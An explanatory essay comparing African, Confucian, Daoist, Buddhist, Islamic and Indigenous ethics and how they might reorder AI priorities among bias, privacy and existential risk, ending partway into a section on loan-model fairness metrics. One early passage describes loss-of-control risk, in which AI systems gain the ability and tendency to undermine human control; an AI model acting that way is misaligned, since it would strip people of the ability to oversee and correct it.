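# Non-Western ethical traditions and the priorities they set for AI: bias, privacy and existential risk

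## What is being compared, and what does it mean to set a priority?

AI ethics is the branch of applied ethics concerned with how people ought to build, use and restrain artificial intelligence (AI). Most of its arguments rely on moral theories from Europe and North America. Over the past decade, a number of philosophers and engineers have asked how the field would change if it also drew on African, Confucian, Daoist, Buddhist, Islamic and Indigenous ethics. Some of them think these traditions would lead the field to rank the dangers of AI differently.

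Many of the traditions are forms of relational ethics, in which relationships, and not only individuals, are a basic source of moral reasons. A much-discussed example is Ubuntu, a family of sub-Saharan African ethical views according to which a person becomes fully a person through good relationships with others.

Setting a priority means deciding what gets scarce money, talent, law or attention first, which is narrower than saying what matters. In February 2026, for example, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) limited its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. The stated reason was that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, would look at the broader concerns, so bias could be dropped without anyone having to argue that it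 is unimportant. Nominees from China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia sat on the panel that reviewed the draft, so the choice cannot simply be called Western, although the writing team had the final say.

### The dangers

Bias here means that an AI system treats some groups of people worse than others without good reason, often because of the data used to build it. For example, speech recognition software that mishears some groups of speakers more often than others serves them worse through no fault of their own. Claudia Lopez Lloreda described this problem in Scientific American, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics October 2020* (2020) lists her article in its chapter on bias and algorithmic injustice.

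Bengio and colleagues define privacy in their glossary as "a person's right to control how others access or process data about them." In 2020, during the pandemic, the journalist Alfred Ng warned CNET readers that the face-mask selfies they posted could be training the next facial recognition tool. People had shared the pictures with friends, but a company could use them in a way that nobody in them had agreed to. The glossary's definition gives the right to a single person, an assumption that a relational thinker need not accept.

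Both are near-term harms, meaning harms from AI systems already in use. Catastrophic risk is the chance of damage to human wellbeing on a global scale, up to and including extinction. An example would be a pandemic that someone starts with a pathogen an AI system helped design. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

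Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The standard AI case is loss of control, in which one or more systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, the systems would need both the ability and the tendency to undermine human control, and people would have to deploy them where they had the opportunity. Experts disagree about whether an outcome as bad as extinction is plausible. People can count cases of bias, but human extinction has never happened, so the argument for worrying about it has to rest on capabilities, tendencies and probabilities.

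### Three Western theories

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that can be expected to produce the most good and the least bad in the long run, counting everyone's wellbeing equally. The standard version treats the good as subjective, such as pleasure, satisfied preferences or positive emotions. Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, argues on African grounds against building machines to maximise utility. In a chapter of Okyere-Manu's collection *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), he grants that programmers have a reason to like the theory, because it looks quantifiable and they can therefore hope to code it.

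Kantians, named after Immanuel Kant, judge an act by whether it follows a rule that reason could prescribe to everyone, whatever the results. They hold that persons have a dignity grounded in their capacity for autonomy, and that nobody may use them merely as a means to a greater good. Kantianism belongs to a wider family of duty-first theories called deontology.

Virtue ethicists, whose tradition goes back to Aristotle, start with character. They ask what an honest or prudent person would do, and how people become honest or prudent through habit. The Quartz opinion essay *The case for uniting the East and West to build ethical AI* describes virtue ethics as closer to Eastern ethics than the other two theories are.

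### How the debate began

The debate took shape inside an engineering association, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). On 13 December 2016 it invited public comment on the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of proposals from over one hundred experts. For the second version, a committee led by Jared Bielby wrote the chapter *Classical Ethics in A/IS* (autonomous and intelligent systems). The committee objected to a Western "monopoly" on ethics and looked at three other traditions.

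According to the committee, Buddhists call an action good when it leads towards Liberation, the end of suffering, and regard the self as a set of connected parts and episodes with no separate existence. In Shinto, the indigenous religion of Japan, everything has a spirit, so a robot is as natural a part of the world as a forest or a thunderstorm. The pages on Ubuntu are the most useful to engineers, who can use them to ask of any system how it affects the community in which it operates.

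Parts of the chapter are thin. The committee conceded that there was very little research, "if any at all," on Ubuntu and AI. It also wrote that Buddhists accept that Liberation is good without asking why, which understates the long history of Buddhist argument.

Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher of technology who took part in the work, told the American news programme The World that AI ethicists mostly appeal to values such as freedom and autonomy, and spoke of a "domination of Western philosophy." In the same report, Bielby described the committee's work as a starting place from which each culture or government might write its own standards.

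The later First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* names Ubuntu, Shinto, Confucian and Mohist ethics (the last after an ancient Chinese school) in its introduction, but it is hard to find anything these traditions changed in its principles. A paragraph before naming them, the introduction sets the goal as eudaimonia, Aristotle's word for flourishing. The eight general principles that follow are human rights, wellbeing, data agency, effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse and competence. None of them mentions community or relationships, and the one on data is about giving individuals control. Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, made a similar complaint about the whole field in the foreword to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's 2020 survey. Gal pointed to more than 180 sets of AI principles, largely repetitive, and to a run of initiatives that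 remained mostly Western in focus.

### What "non-Western" can mean

People in this debate disagree about where the West ends and what Western ethics holds. Quartz's essay puts Africa and the Middle East in "the East" and offers Ubuntu as an example of Eastern ethics. John Havens, executive director of the IEEE initiative, told Inverse that Western traditions from Aristotle onwards look to the individual before the community. The initiative's own classical ethics chapter gives nearly the opposite account. It describes Aristotle as tying a person's character to the family and the city, and Kant as the one who moved morality inside an isolated self.

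*How the West Was One* (Metz 2014) gives the most useful account of such labels. A geographical label refers to features that have long been salient in a place in a way that they have tended not to be elsewhere. Baseball is American in this sense, although Cubans and Japanese play it and many Americans don't care for it. Respect for ancestors is African in the same sense. Metz repeats the point for ethics in Okyere-Manu's collection, where "African" covers values salient among the indigenous black peoples south of the Sahara. A value can count as African even if some Africans don't hold it and some non-Africans do.

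This makes claims about a tradition checkable. If someone calls a value African, we can look and may find that it is not salient there. Metz surveyed more than 65 post-war texts on African higher education and found their writers mostly concerned with the development of society, local culture and moral personhood. But this kind of account is less useful for "non-Western," which covers every tradition outside the West. A Confucian and a Muslim need not share any doctrine. Metz's strongest claim about the traditions of the East and the South together is that they are typically more communitarian than the Western one.

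Even that is a matter of degree, because relational views exist in the West too. Care ethics, which the American philosopher Nel Noddings helped to found in the 1980s, starts from the relation between a person who cares and a person who receives care. Metz acknowledges Noddings as an exception but replies that such positions are rare in Western thought about education. That may be a fair description, but a relational argument about AI still need not come from outside the West, and a Western reader can accept one without adopting another culture.

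Some critics go further. In *Please throw 'Western' and 'the West' into the colonial dustbin*, Boele van Hensbroek (2021) wants to drop both terms, and in *African Philosophy in the Eyes of the West*, Etieyibo finds cultural imperialism in Metz's own presentation of Ubuntu. The broader charge that comparisons like these treat whole cultures as uniform is serious and needs separate treatment.

None of this requires relativism, the view that a culture's own norms determine what is right for its members. Metz rejects relativism in Okyere-Manu's collection because majorities can be wrong, as Americans were about slavery in the nineteenth century. The reason to consult African ethics is that any long-standing tradition has probably noticed something true. This is closer to ethical pluralism, the view that several moral traditions can be sound and should inform shared norms, though not every view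 is equally good.

### Ethics researchers and safety researchers

AI researchers already disagree about priorities, and they divide by research community rather than by continent. The AI ethics community works on fairness, accountability and harms that people suffer now. The AI safety community works on keeping very capable systems under control, and took much of its early direction from philosophers of existential risk. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) try to measure how separate the two communities are.

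The study started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept 6,442 after filtering by keyword and then with a language model. It then linked co-authors among the 4,564 researchers who had at least two papers in the set. Safety researchers and ethics researchers mostly worked within their own group, which accounted for 83.1% of collaborations. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random.

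The gap is real, but by Roytburg and Miller's own keyword count, 51% of those 4,564 people had a mixed record, with some safety and some ethics in it. Roytburg and Miller also emphasize that the best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps. The figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so most of that concentration reflects a few people who co-author widely. The study covers only conference papers, so it largely leaves out philosophers such as Metz, who publish in journals and edited books.

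In Roytburg and Miller's reading, two complaints keep the camps apart. Ethics researchers object that talk of unlikely future disasters diverts money and attention from people whom AI already harms, and they blame longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Safety researchers object that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on. A document can easily end up on one side. The First Edition of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* included a chapter on classical ethics but omitted the planned one on superintelligence for what its editors called "timing reasons."

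### Four places where a priority can change

Suppose a government can fund one new team, either to audit the speech recognition in public offices for bias or to test how much AI models help with biological weapons. Two ministers may disagree about which to fund only because one thinks an attack is more likely. That is a disagreement about facts, and no tradition's ethics will settle it. Ethics can change the priority at four points. We separate these points to make the traditions easier to compare, though none of the traditions is described this way by its own thinkers.

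Priorities depend partly on what counts as harm. A minister who thinks of harm as lost individual wellbeing will add up the hours and benefits people lose when speech-recognition software gets their words wrong. A minister who thinks relationships are valuable in themselves may see a further loss if speakers of a minority language stop using it in public because the software doesn't recognize it. That loss would strengthen the case for auditing the software, even though the software is the same.

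Ministers can also differ over who counts, and how much. Philosophers use the term moral concern for the consideration owed to a being or group for its own sake. It may extend to animals, ancestors, a people as a whole or future generations. It may also come in degrees. A utilitarian weighs everyone equally, whereas someone who accepts partiality gives more weight to relatives than to strangers. The effect on the budget is not obvious. Counting future generations favours the weapons team, but partiality might too, since a pandemic would also kill one's relatives.

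People who agree on what the harms are and whom they affect can still set different priorities if they use different rules to rank options. A utilitarian who multiplies harms by their probabilities will treat a one-in-10,000 chance of ten million deaths as equal to a thousand certain deaths, so a small chance of a vast loss can outweigh a great deal of certain harm. A Kantian may reject this calculation. If the state owes each citizen equal treatment, no benefit to others, however large, can justify violating that duty.

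The last question is who decides the priorities. A minister might hold that the people a system affects must have a say before anyone ranks them. The IEEE committee recommends something similar, telling designers to work closely with the communities they build for. Wong, whom the committee quotes, warns that whoever writes standards also decides which values a developer must hold to count as a member of the global research network. A community that starts from other values may therefore find its priorities ruled out before it has stated them.

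## Whom and what do these traditions hold to matter morally?

What people count as harm, and who they think can be harmed, depends on moral doctrines that long predate computers. Among the relational traditions, the African one has gone furthest towards an explicit theory of right action. In *A Relational Moral Theory*, Metz (2022) notes that Confucians and care ethicists have mostly declined to build such theories, and he sets out to build one. The debate he joined had long centred on what it takes to be a person.

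### Becoming a person

Wareham (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood*, distinguishes two uses of the word "person." Western philosophers arguing about abortion usually want to know which beings pass a threshold that gives them full rights. In African thought, a person is more often someone who has achieved moral excellence, which is a matter of degree. The Kenyan philosopher D. A. Masolo writes that the project of becoming a person "is always incomplete." Wareham illustrates the difference with a story about Kenneth Kaunda, who as president of Zambia reportedly puzzled the guests at a meeting with Margaret Thatcher by calling her "truly a person." Kaunda intended high praise, but to Western ears he had said only that she was human. The threshold is a question about moral concern, and it helps to keep it separate from the question of who has achieved moral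 excellence.

Kwame Gyekye, the Ghanaian philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *African Ethics*, finds the same idea in everyday speech. When someone is often cruel or selfish, speakers of Akan, Ghana's most widely spoken language, say *onnye onipa*, "he is not a person." Yoruba speakers in Nigeria have an equivalent phrase. They mean that he lacks traits such as generosity or respect for others, not that he isn't human. "Person" can also mean simply a human being, as when a hunter says "he is a person" to stop a companion from shooting at a shape in the forest. In Gyekye's account, traits like generosity and respect are good because they promote human welfare. He reports that traditional Akan thinkers, when asked how they know an act is good, never answered that God had said so.

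Southern Africans often call this kind of virtue *ubuntu*, which means humanness in the Nguni languages. In *Community in African Moral-Political Philosophy*, Metz (2024) contrasts it with the classical Greek view that virtue lies in governing oneself or in knowledge. A hermit with perfect self-control might have some of the Greek virtues but no ubuntu.

Gyekye says explicitly that someone who fails at personhood keeps their rights and that the community still owes them moral concern. Wareham knows of nobody who has made basic rights depend on excellence. Polycarp Ikuenobe comes close, though, in a passage that Metz quotes, where he holds that dignity requires people to use their capacities morally as well as have them. On that view a cruel person's dignity is in doubt, so anyone who wants to set priorities by personhood should first say whether people with little of it still count in full.

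### Menkiti and Gyekye

Ifeanyi Menkiti, a Nigerian philosopher, gave a strong version of the communal view in a 1984 essay. He began with a sentence by the Kenyan theologian John Mbiti, "I am, because we are; and since we are, therefore I am." Menkiti concluded that the community comes before the individual, and that the community, not an inborn quality such as reason or memory, makes someone a person. In his view, children are not yet persons and become persons by carrying out the duties of their station. He cited as evidence that speakers of English and many other languages call a baby "it," and that African communities hold elaborate funerals for the old but little ritual mourning for a child.

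Gyekye (2002), in *Person and community in African thought*, rejects both arguments. He finds it odd to draw conclusions about African thought from English grammar. Akan speakers use one pronoun for men, women, babies and dogs, so Menkiti's test would deny personhood even to the oldest men. In the Ga-Dangme languages, also of Ghana, the same pronoun even covers stones. He argues that the scale of a funeral depends on what the dead person achieved and contributed, so some old people get plain ones. Akan people hold back their grief over a child because they fear that too much of it will leave the mother infertile, or drive the child too far away to be born again.

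These replies rebut the evidence for the thesis but do not disprove the thesis itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person* recommends reasoning from social practices back to a concept of the person, as philosophers of Akan thought often do. This method can lead to opposite concepts, as it did when Menkiti and Gyekye started from the same funeral customs.

Gyekye argues against the thesis, though he agrees that nobody flourishes alone and cites an Akan maxim that a person is not a palm tree, complete in itself. He argues that people also have reason, a capacity for virtue and a will of their own, which a community can nurture but does not create. People use these to examine the customs they inherit, and sometimes to reject them. Gyekye takes changes in communal values over time as evidence that individuals can judge those values for themselves.

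Gyekye calls his position moderate communitarianism. He holds that individuals have rights that a communal society must recognise, because they have dignity. One can derive that dignity from the Akan maxim that all persons are children of God or, as Kant did, from reflection on human nature. Gyekye was partly arguing against political leaders such as Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana and Léopold Senghor of Senegal, who had presented socialism as a successor to African communal life and, he thought, had left no room for individual rights.

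The two philosophers are closer than their labels suggest. In the paper, Gyekye insists that infants are persons and that people can fail to achieve social status, not personhood. In his later encyclopedia entry, children are only potentially persons, and an individual earns personhood by moral achievement, which is nearly what Menkiti said. Horsthemke's *African communalism, persons, and the case of non human animals* describes Gyekye as treating personhood as automatic at birth, which is true only of the earlier text. Horsthemke also doubts how communitarian Gyekye's view is. The disagreement that matters most for policy is whether an individual's rights can stop a community from acting for the common good. A strong communitarian has trouble explaining how they could.

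### Metz's principle

Personhood concerns what makes a human being good, but it doesn't explain why a bad human being, or a stranger, should matter. African philosophers have given several answers. The most radical is that only the clan, as a group stretching across generations, ultimately matters. Others base a person's dignity on belonging to a clan, or on belonging to the human family. In his chapter for Okyere-Manu's collection, Metz also describes a belief in vital force, an invisible energy from God that human beings have more of than anything else we can see. He rejects clan membership as a basis for dignity because it leaves outsiders with no claim on the clan's members.

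Metz's own answer is people's capacity for harmonious relationship, which *A Relational Theory of Dignity and Human Rights* (Metz, 2024) divides into two parts. People identify with each other when they think of themselves as a "we" and coordinate so that each can pursue their aims. They show solidarity when they meet each other's needs, typically out of sympathy and for the other's sake. Neighbours do both when they go from plot to plot bringing in one another's harvest, a practice that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists in its summary of Metz on Ubuntu. In ordinary English, the combination is called friendliness. In Metz's theory, an act is right if it respects people's capacity to relate in this way and wrong if it degrades that capacity.

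Respecting people's capacity to relate is different from producing as much harmony as possible. Metz (2025), in *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory*, discusses a peacekeeper who shoots attackers to stop them killing a woman of another ethnicity. Shooting people is extremely unfriendly, but the peacekeeper acts permissibly because the attackers are misusing their own capacity to relate and threatening hers. Under the theory, nobody may normally treat an innocent person in a very unfriendly way, even if doing so would bring about more friendliness overall. Metz acknowledges a debt to Kant on rights and respect, and here he sides with Kant against the utilitarians.

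Metz argues that people have dignity because they can be both subjects and objects of friendly relationships, able to care for others and be cared for by them, whereas Kantians base dignity on autonomy. A Kantian will object that needing other people is a weakness and can hardly be what makes us valuable. Metz replies that believers rarely picture the greatest possible being as solitary, and that if relating to others can be part of God's greatness, it can be part of human dignity too. This analogy works better for giving care than for needing it, and it will not persuade someone who doesn't picture God this way.

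On this account, grave human rights violations are cases of extreme unfriendliness. A slaveholder treats people as outsiders, overrides their aims and harms them without sympathy. A rich state also violates people's rights if it leaves them without water or shelter that it could easily provide.

Kantians condemn most of the acts that Metz's theory condemns, so Metz looks for a case that separates the two. Suppose one group sets out to erase another's way of life because it thinks itself superior, but goes slowly enough that nobody is ever too disoriented to make their own choices. The project seems wrong even though it leaves everyone's freedom intact. On Metz's theory, it is wrong because it attacks a way of life that people share. But a Kantian could object to the contempt behind the project, so the example doesn't fully separate the theories.

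The theory also ranks beings. Humans can be both subjects and objects of friendship, while most animals can only be objects, and plants and rocks can be neither. So humans have full standing, animals have partial standing, and Metz would save a chimpanzee before a cat and a cat before a worm. He argues that a human being with severe dementia still ranks above an animal because people are more able to share a life with that human being. Partial standing still rules out hunting for sport and eating animals merely for the taste.

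The philosopher Darrel Moellendorf objects that wolves and orcas seem to cooperate with people too. Metz doubts that these animals grasp another mind's aims as separate from their own, but grants that chimpanzees might be an exception. Moellendorf also asks what moral status a species or an ecosystem has under the theory. Metz answers that they have none of their own, but that people should protect them for the sake of the humans and animals that depend on them.

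Metz moved to South Africa from the United States in 1999 and admits that he has been selective with African sources. For example, he gives ancestors no essential role in his theory because their existence is a contested metaphysical claim. Mogobe Ramose describes the Ubuntu community as having three tiers: the living, the ancestors and those not yet born. Whether Metz's version is still African enough is a question for critics within the Ubuntu tradition.

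### Equal dignity and special duties

Metz's theory makes relationships basic, and it uses this one principle to support both universal rights and partiality. It distinguishes the capacity to relate from actual relationships. The capacity gives dignity to nearly every human being, including people nobody in one's own community will ever meet. Actual relationships add a further reason to help those with whom one has shared a life.

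Edwin Etieyibo objects to the claim that a firm owes more to its own community. He asks why such a firm shouldn't sell cigarettes to distant strangers and bring the profits home. Metz replies that partiality never permits gravely harming innocent people, and that selling addicts something that may kill them is a grave harm.

Etieyibo's other case is harder because it concerns benefits. A parent must choose between sending a textbook or farming tool to someone abroad who urgently needs it and giving a son a toy or new shoes. Metz says the choice depends on whether the boy has other toys and whether his old shoes are worn through or so scruffy that people stare. He concludes that a parent may sometimes meet a child's moderate needs before a stranger's urgent ones. But he gives no rule for how much extra weight closeness deserves, which someone dividing a budget would need, and he offers no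 algorithm for conflicts over the environment either.

Some African philosophers doubt that their tradition is partial at all. Gyekye cites an Akan maxim, "humanity has no boundary," which means that cultivating friendship with other people, unlike cultivating a field, has no limit. Kwasi Wiredu, another Ghanaian philosopher, put impartiality at the centre of ethics and told people to imagine themselves in the other's place. He used this test to condemn an old custom of killing a dead king's servants so that they could accompany him, because a king who imagined being the servant would not accept it.

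Molefe (2016), in *African Ethics and Partiality*, disagrees, pointing to the high value Africans place on family and to ancestors, whom each family honours as its own. His main argument is that personhood requires people to achieve excellence within their own lives and relationships, while impartiality would require them to step outside these. He also quotes Wiredu's remark that charity "must start at home." The argument from personhood is weaker than the other two, since someone might achieve excellence by treating strangers as family. But Wiredu and Molefe may both be right, because Wiredu's example is about whom one may kill and Molefe's are about whom to help first, a distinction Metz's theory also makes.

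Even people who accept partiality can object to Metz's reason for it. Molefe returned to the subject a year later in *Relational Ethics and Partiality*, which raises what philosophers call the focus problem. A father who helps his daughter because of their relationship seems to value the relationship when he should value her.

### Confucian ethics

Metz writes that philosophers working in English have learned only in the past fifteen years or so how closely classical Confucianism resembles the relational side of African ethics. In both, people become good through their relationships, but Confucians are more specific about which ones. When a duke asks about government in the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius (551–479 BCE), Confucius answers that the ruler should be a ruler, the minister a minister, the father a father and the son a son. Mencius, an influential follower in the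 fourth century BCE, lists five relationships, each with its own standard, such as affection between parent and child and trust between friends.

These role duties bind superiors too. When a king asked Mencius whether a minister may kill his sovereign, Mencius replied that a ruler who ruins humaneness and justice is a mere "fellow." He said he had heard of the execution of the fellow Zhou, but not of the killing of a ruler.

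Confucian moral concern is graded. Mencius teaches affection for one's kin, humaneness towards people in general and a sparing kindness towards other creatures. He defended this against the followers of Mozi, who wanted everyone to care for other families as they did for their own. To Mencius, that amounted to having no father. In the *Analects*, a governor boasts of a man so upright that he testified against his father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that among his own people, fathers cover up for sons and sons for fathers. Critics see this as an excuse for nepotism, and it is hard to deny that officials could use it as one.

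Graded concern still reaches strangers. Mencius says that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity, and not because they knew the parents or wanted praise. In his view, people grow morally by extending this kind of feeling outwards, which takes practice. *The Great Learning*, a short Confucian classic, traces peace in the world back to well-governed states, then to well-ordered families, and finally to individuals who cultivate themselves.

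Confucians do some of their self-cultivation alone. Qingjuan Sun argues that they therefore have an ethics of solitude, which Metz's theory lacks. Metz replies that most of the self-cultivation Sun describes is a way of learning to treat others well, and that he can accept all of it. He concedes that Sun's brief remark about a right to be alone raises some difficulty for an ethic that makes coming closer to others a duty.

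Mencius recommends discretion in hard cases. Propriety forbade a man to touch his brother's wife, but when asked whether a man should pull her out if she were drowning, Mencius said that only a wolf would let her drown.

### Daoist ethics

The Daoist classics often mock this moral effort. According to the *Daodejing*, which tradition attributes to Laozi, people began to talk of humaneness and righteousness only after they had lost the great Way, or *dao*. In the same book, humans model themselves on the earth, the earth on heaven, heaven on the Way, and the Way on what is so of itself. People are part of a larger order and do not set its standards. Heaven and earth are "not humane" and treat all things as straw dogs, the ritual figures that people threw away after a sacrifice.

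A story in the *Zhuangzi*, the other great Daoist classic, illustrates what counts as harm on this view. A seabird lands outside the capital of Lu, and the marquis welcomes it with wine, court music and the meat of an ox. The terrified bird eats nothing and dies within three days. The marquis had treated the bird as he would have liked to be treated himself, so the story is a good objection to the Golden Rule, and to a careless use of Wiredu's test. The Daoist remedy is *wuwei*, acting without forcing things against their nature.

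It is hard to derive duties from Daoist texts. The *Daodejing* names compassion first among its three treasures, but it also says that the sage treats people as straw dogs, ritual objects that were discarded after use. A reader could conclude from this that Daoists have no ethics of concern at all. The safest reading is probably that they distrust anyone who is sure of knowing what is good for others. They therefore have much more to say about how to intervene than about whom to help first.

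### Buddhist ethics

Buddhists also deny that human beings stand apart from the rest of nature, but they derive a far more demanding ethic from this view. Buddhist ethicists start from suffering. In an early discourse on not-self, the Buddha goes through the body, feelings, perceptions, mental habits and consciousness, and argues that none of them can be a permanent self because none lasts or obeys our wishes. Buddhists hold that everything, including a person, arises in dependence on conditions and ends when those conditions do.

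Śāntideva, an eighth-century Indian monk, used these doctrines to argue for impartial concern in the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a guide to the path of those who seek awakening for the sake of all beings. He writes that a person is like a queue or an army, a single name for many things, so no suffering has a lasting owner. If suffering is worth preventing at all, then it is worth preventing no matter whose it is. Since everyone agrees that their own suffering is worth preventing, they should try to prevent everybody's. Śāntideva adds that people already protect their future selves from pain they do not feel now, so it is inconsistent for them to ignore other people's pain just because they do not feel it.

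The philosopher Paul Williams objected in *Altruism and Reality* (1998) that pain without someone who feels it makes no sense. Another difficulty is that someone who really stopped believing in selves might lose their reason to avoid their own pain, and would then have no such reason to extend to others. The argument can survive in a weaker form, because Śāntideva also makes the simpler point, which needs no theory of the self, that other people's suffering is just like one's own.

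Buddhist moral concern covers every sentient being, including animals. In the *Metta Sutta*, an early poem on loving-kindness, the Buddha tells his followers to feel towards all beings as a mother feels towards her only child, an idea Mencius would have found absurd. Buddhists do recognise special duties in practice. In another discourse, the Buddha tells a young householder named Sigāla what he owes his parents, teachers, wife, friends and servants. But these duties are part of a well-ordered life and do not imply that a parent's pain is worse than a stranger's.

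Scholars disagree about what kind of theory Buddhist ethics is. Charles Goodman reads it as close to utilitarianism, while Damien Keown reads it as closer to Aristotle's ethics of character. The difference shows in hard cases, such as one in a Mahāyāna scripture where a ship's captain kills a robber who is about to murder five hundred merchants. The captain acts partly to save the robber from the consequences of the crime, and accepts that he may go to hell for it himself. Other Buddhists hold that no one can kill with a pure mind.

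### Islamic ethics

Islam has a much firmer idea of the individual, in which each person has a soul and answers to God for what they have done. Metz notes that Muslims widely ground human dignity in the Qur'an's description of human beings as God's vicegerents on earth, who act in God's place or in line with God's will. Animals also matter morally, and the Qur'an describes them as communities like human ones.

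Jurists turned these beliefs into a method for ranking goods. Abū Ḥāmid al-Ghazālī, a Persian scholar who died in 1111, argued that God's law exists to protect five things: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. He defined *maṣlaḥa*, or public benefit, as whatever protects them. In the fourteenth century Abū Isḥāq al-Shāṭibī of Granada developed the scheme into a full theory. Both men ranked necessities, without which life falls into disorder, above needs, which relieve hardship, and put refinements last. This ranking is the closest any tradition compared here comes to an explicit order of priorities.

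Al-Ghazālī tested the idea on a case in which an enemy army advances behind a screen of Muslim captives. If the defenders hold back, the enemy will overrun the whole community and kill the captives as well. Al-Ghazālī allowed the defenders to shoot, but only because the danger was a matter of necessity, was certain and threatened everyone. He did not allow the passengers of a sinking boat to throw one person overboard, because that would save only a particular group. A utilitarian would count lives in both cases. Al-Ghazālī's conditions are much stricter, and a merely possible disaster would not meet them.

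Jurists have disagreed about how far appeals to public benefit can go. Al-Ghazālī kept them within the purposes of revealed law, whereas Najm al-Dīn al-Ṭūfī, who died in 1316, would let public benefit override specific texts in worldly dealings. Broader appeals give more power to whoever defines the benefit. Legal maxims somewhat limit these appeals. The Ottoman civil code of the 1870s, for instance, included the rule that averting harm comes before securing a benefit.

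Muslims have extra duties to support parents and other relatives, but they may not favor family when giving testimony. The Qur'an commands believers to bear true witness even against themselves, their parents and their kin. This is close to the opposite of Confucius's view that a son should cover up for a father who has stolen a sheep.

### Indigenous ethics

Indigenous peoples number in the thousands and share no single doctrine, but many regard land and non-human beings as relatives. Robin Wall Kimmerer, a Potawatomi botanist, explains this idea through grammar in *Braiding Sweetgrass* (2013). Potawatomi speakers use animate forms for plants, animals, rocks, water and fire, but an inanimate form for a table. Kimmerer points out that English speakers would never call their grandmother "it," yet they use the word for a tree. She argues that they therefore fail to recognize most of their relatives,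 whereas Menkiti used the same pronoun to argue that babies are not yet persons.

Kin have duties to each other. Kimmerer describes an Honorable Harvest, a set of customs by which people who live by taking other lives ask permission, take only what they need, leave some for others and give something in return. The Lakota scholar Vine Deloria Jr. argued in *God Is Red* (1973) that American Indian peoples find meaning in particular places, while Christians and their heirs find it in history. A duty to a place is hard to trade because no other place can replace it.

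Law sometimes reflects this view. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament recognised the Whanganui River, together with its physical and spiritual elements, as a legal person and a living whole. The river's Māori people have a saying, "I am the river, and the river is me." Metz, by contrast, can justify protecting a river only for the sake of the humans and animals that need it. The kinship also extends to future generations. In the version of the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Great Law that Arthur Parker published in 1916, leaders must keep the unborn of the future nation in view.

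These writers give no formula for resolving conflicts between relatives' claims. The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte stresses consent, trust, accountability and reciprocity, which people must build before a crisis. Whyte worries that people rushing to act on climate change will override Indigenous peoples again. The worry is reasonable, but it offers little help when a decision cannot wait.

### Where the traditions disagree

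A woman has one dose of painkiller. Her father is in pain, and a stranger is in slightly worse pain. A Confucian would tell her to give the dose to her father and would think less of her if she hesitated. Śāntideva's argument gives her no basic reason to prefer her father, though she may owe him gratitude. Metz's answer would depend on how much worse the stranger's pain is. All three take relationships or interdependence seriously, so a general appeal to "relational" or "non-Western" values cannot settle who should get the dose.

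The table follows the texts and authors discussed above, and other members of each tradition would fill in some cells differently.

| Tradition | Who counts | Is partiality allowed? | Place of the individual | Rule for hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu (Metz's version) | Humans fully, many animals partly, and plants and rivers only for the sake of others | Yes, in giving help, but not as an excuse for gravely harming the innocent | Has dignity through the capacity for relationship, with rights against the group | Respect that capacity in everyone, then weigh need against closeness |
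| Confucian | Family first, then all people, then other creatures | Yes, as a duty | Grows through roles and self-cultivation | Use discretion, and break propriety to save a life |
| Daoist | All things, with no special rank for humans | No clear rule | One part of a larger order | Force as little as possible |
| Buddhist (Śāntideva) | Every being that can suffer | Not at the basic level, though role duties remain | No permanent self | Relieve suffering out of compassion; Buddhists disagree about whether this can justify killing |
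| Islamic (purposes of the law) | Humans as God's vicegerents, and animals as fellow creatures | Yes, in supporting family, but not in giving testimony | A soul that answers to God | Put necessities before needs and refinements, and averting harm before gaining benefits |
| Indigenous (Potawatomi, Māori and Haudenosaunee examples) | Human and non-human relatives, land and waters, and the unborn | Yes, towards one's own place and relations | A relative with responsibilities | Seek consent, take only what is needed and give something back |

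## Do relational ethics change what counts as an unfair AI system?

Engineers usually check an AI system for bias by sorting people into groups and comparing how often the system gives each group a good result, or how often it is wrong about them. They seldom ask what makes someone a person. Critics who draw on Ubuntu and other relational views think this approach leaves out much of what can make a system unfair.

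### What the usual tests measure

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and two groups of 100 people apply. In each group, 50 people would repay. The model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would not, so in each group it approves 40 people who would repay and 5 who would not.

A test of equal approval rates, often called demographic parity, compares the share of each group that gets a loan offer, regardless of who would repay. The model passes because both shares are 45%. A test of equal error rates, often called equalised odds, checks whether one group bears more of the model's mistakes by comparing people across groups who would have behaved the same way. The model passes again because, in both groups, the bank turns away 20% of those who would repay and lends to 10% of those who would not.

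The tests conflict when the groups differ in how many people would repay. If only 30 people in the second group would repay and the error rates stayed the same, the model would approve 31 of its members (24 good borrowers and 7 bad ones), compared with 45 in the first group. The bank could approve equal numbers from both groups only by making the error rates unequal.

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a similar bank, whose model approves fewer members of an ethnic minority, though the gap disappears among applicants with the same income, assets, education and credit history. Members of the minority are less likely to repay because they have faced discrimination in education, housing and work. Some people would call the model unbiased because it is accurate. Others would object that it adds to racial inequality in wealth, and the two sides can't settle their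 disagreement by calculation.

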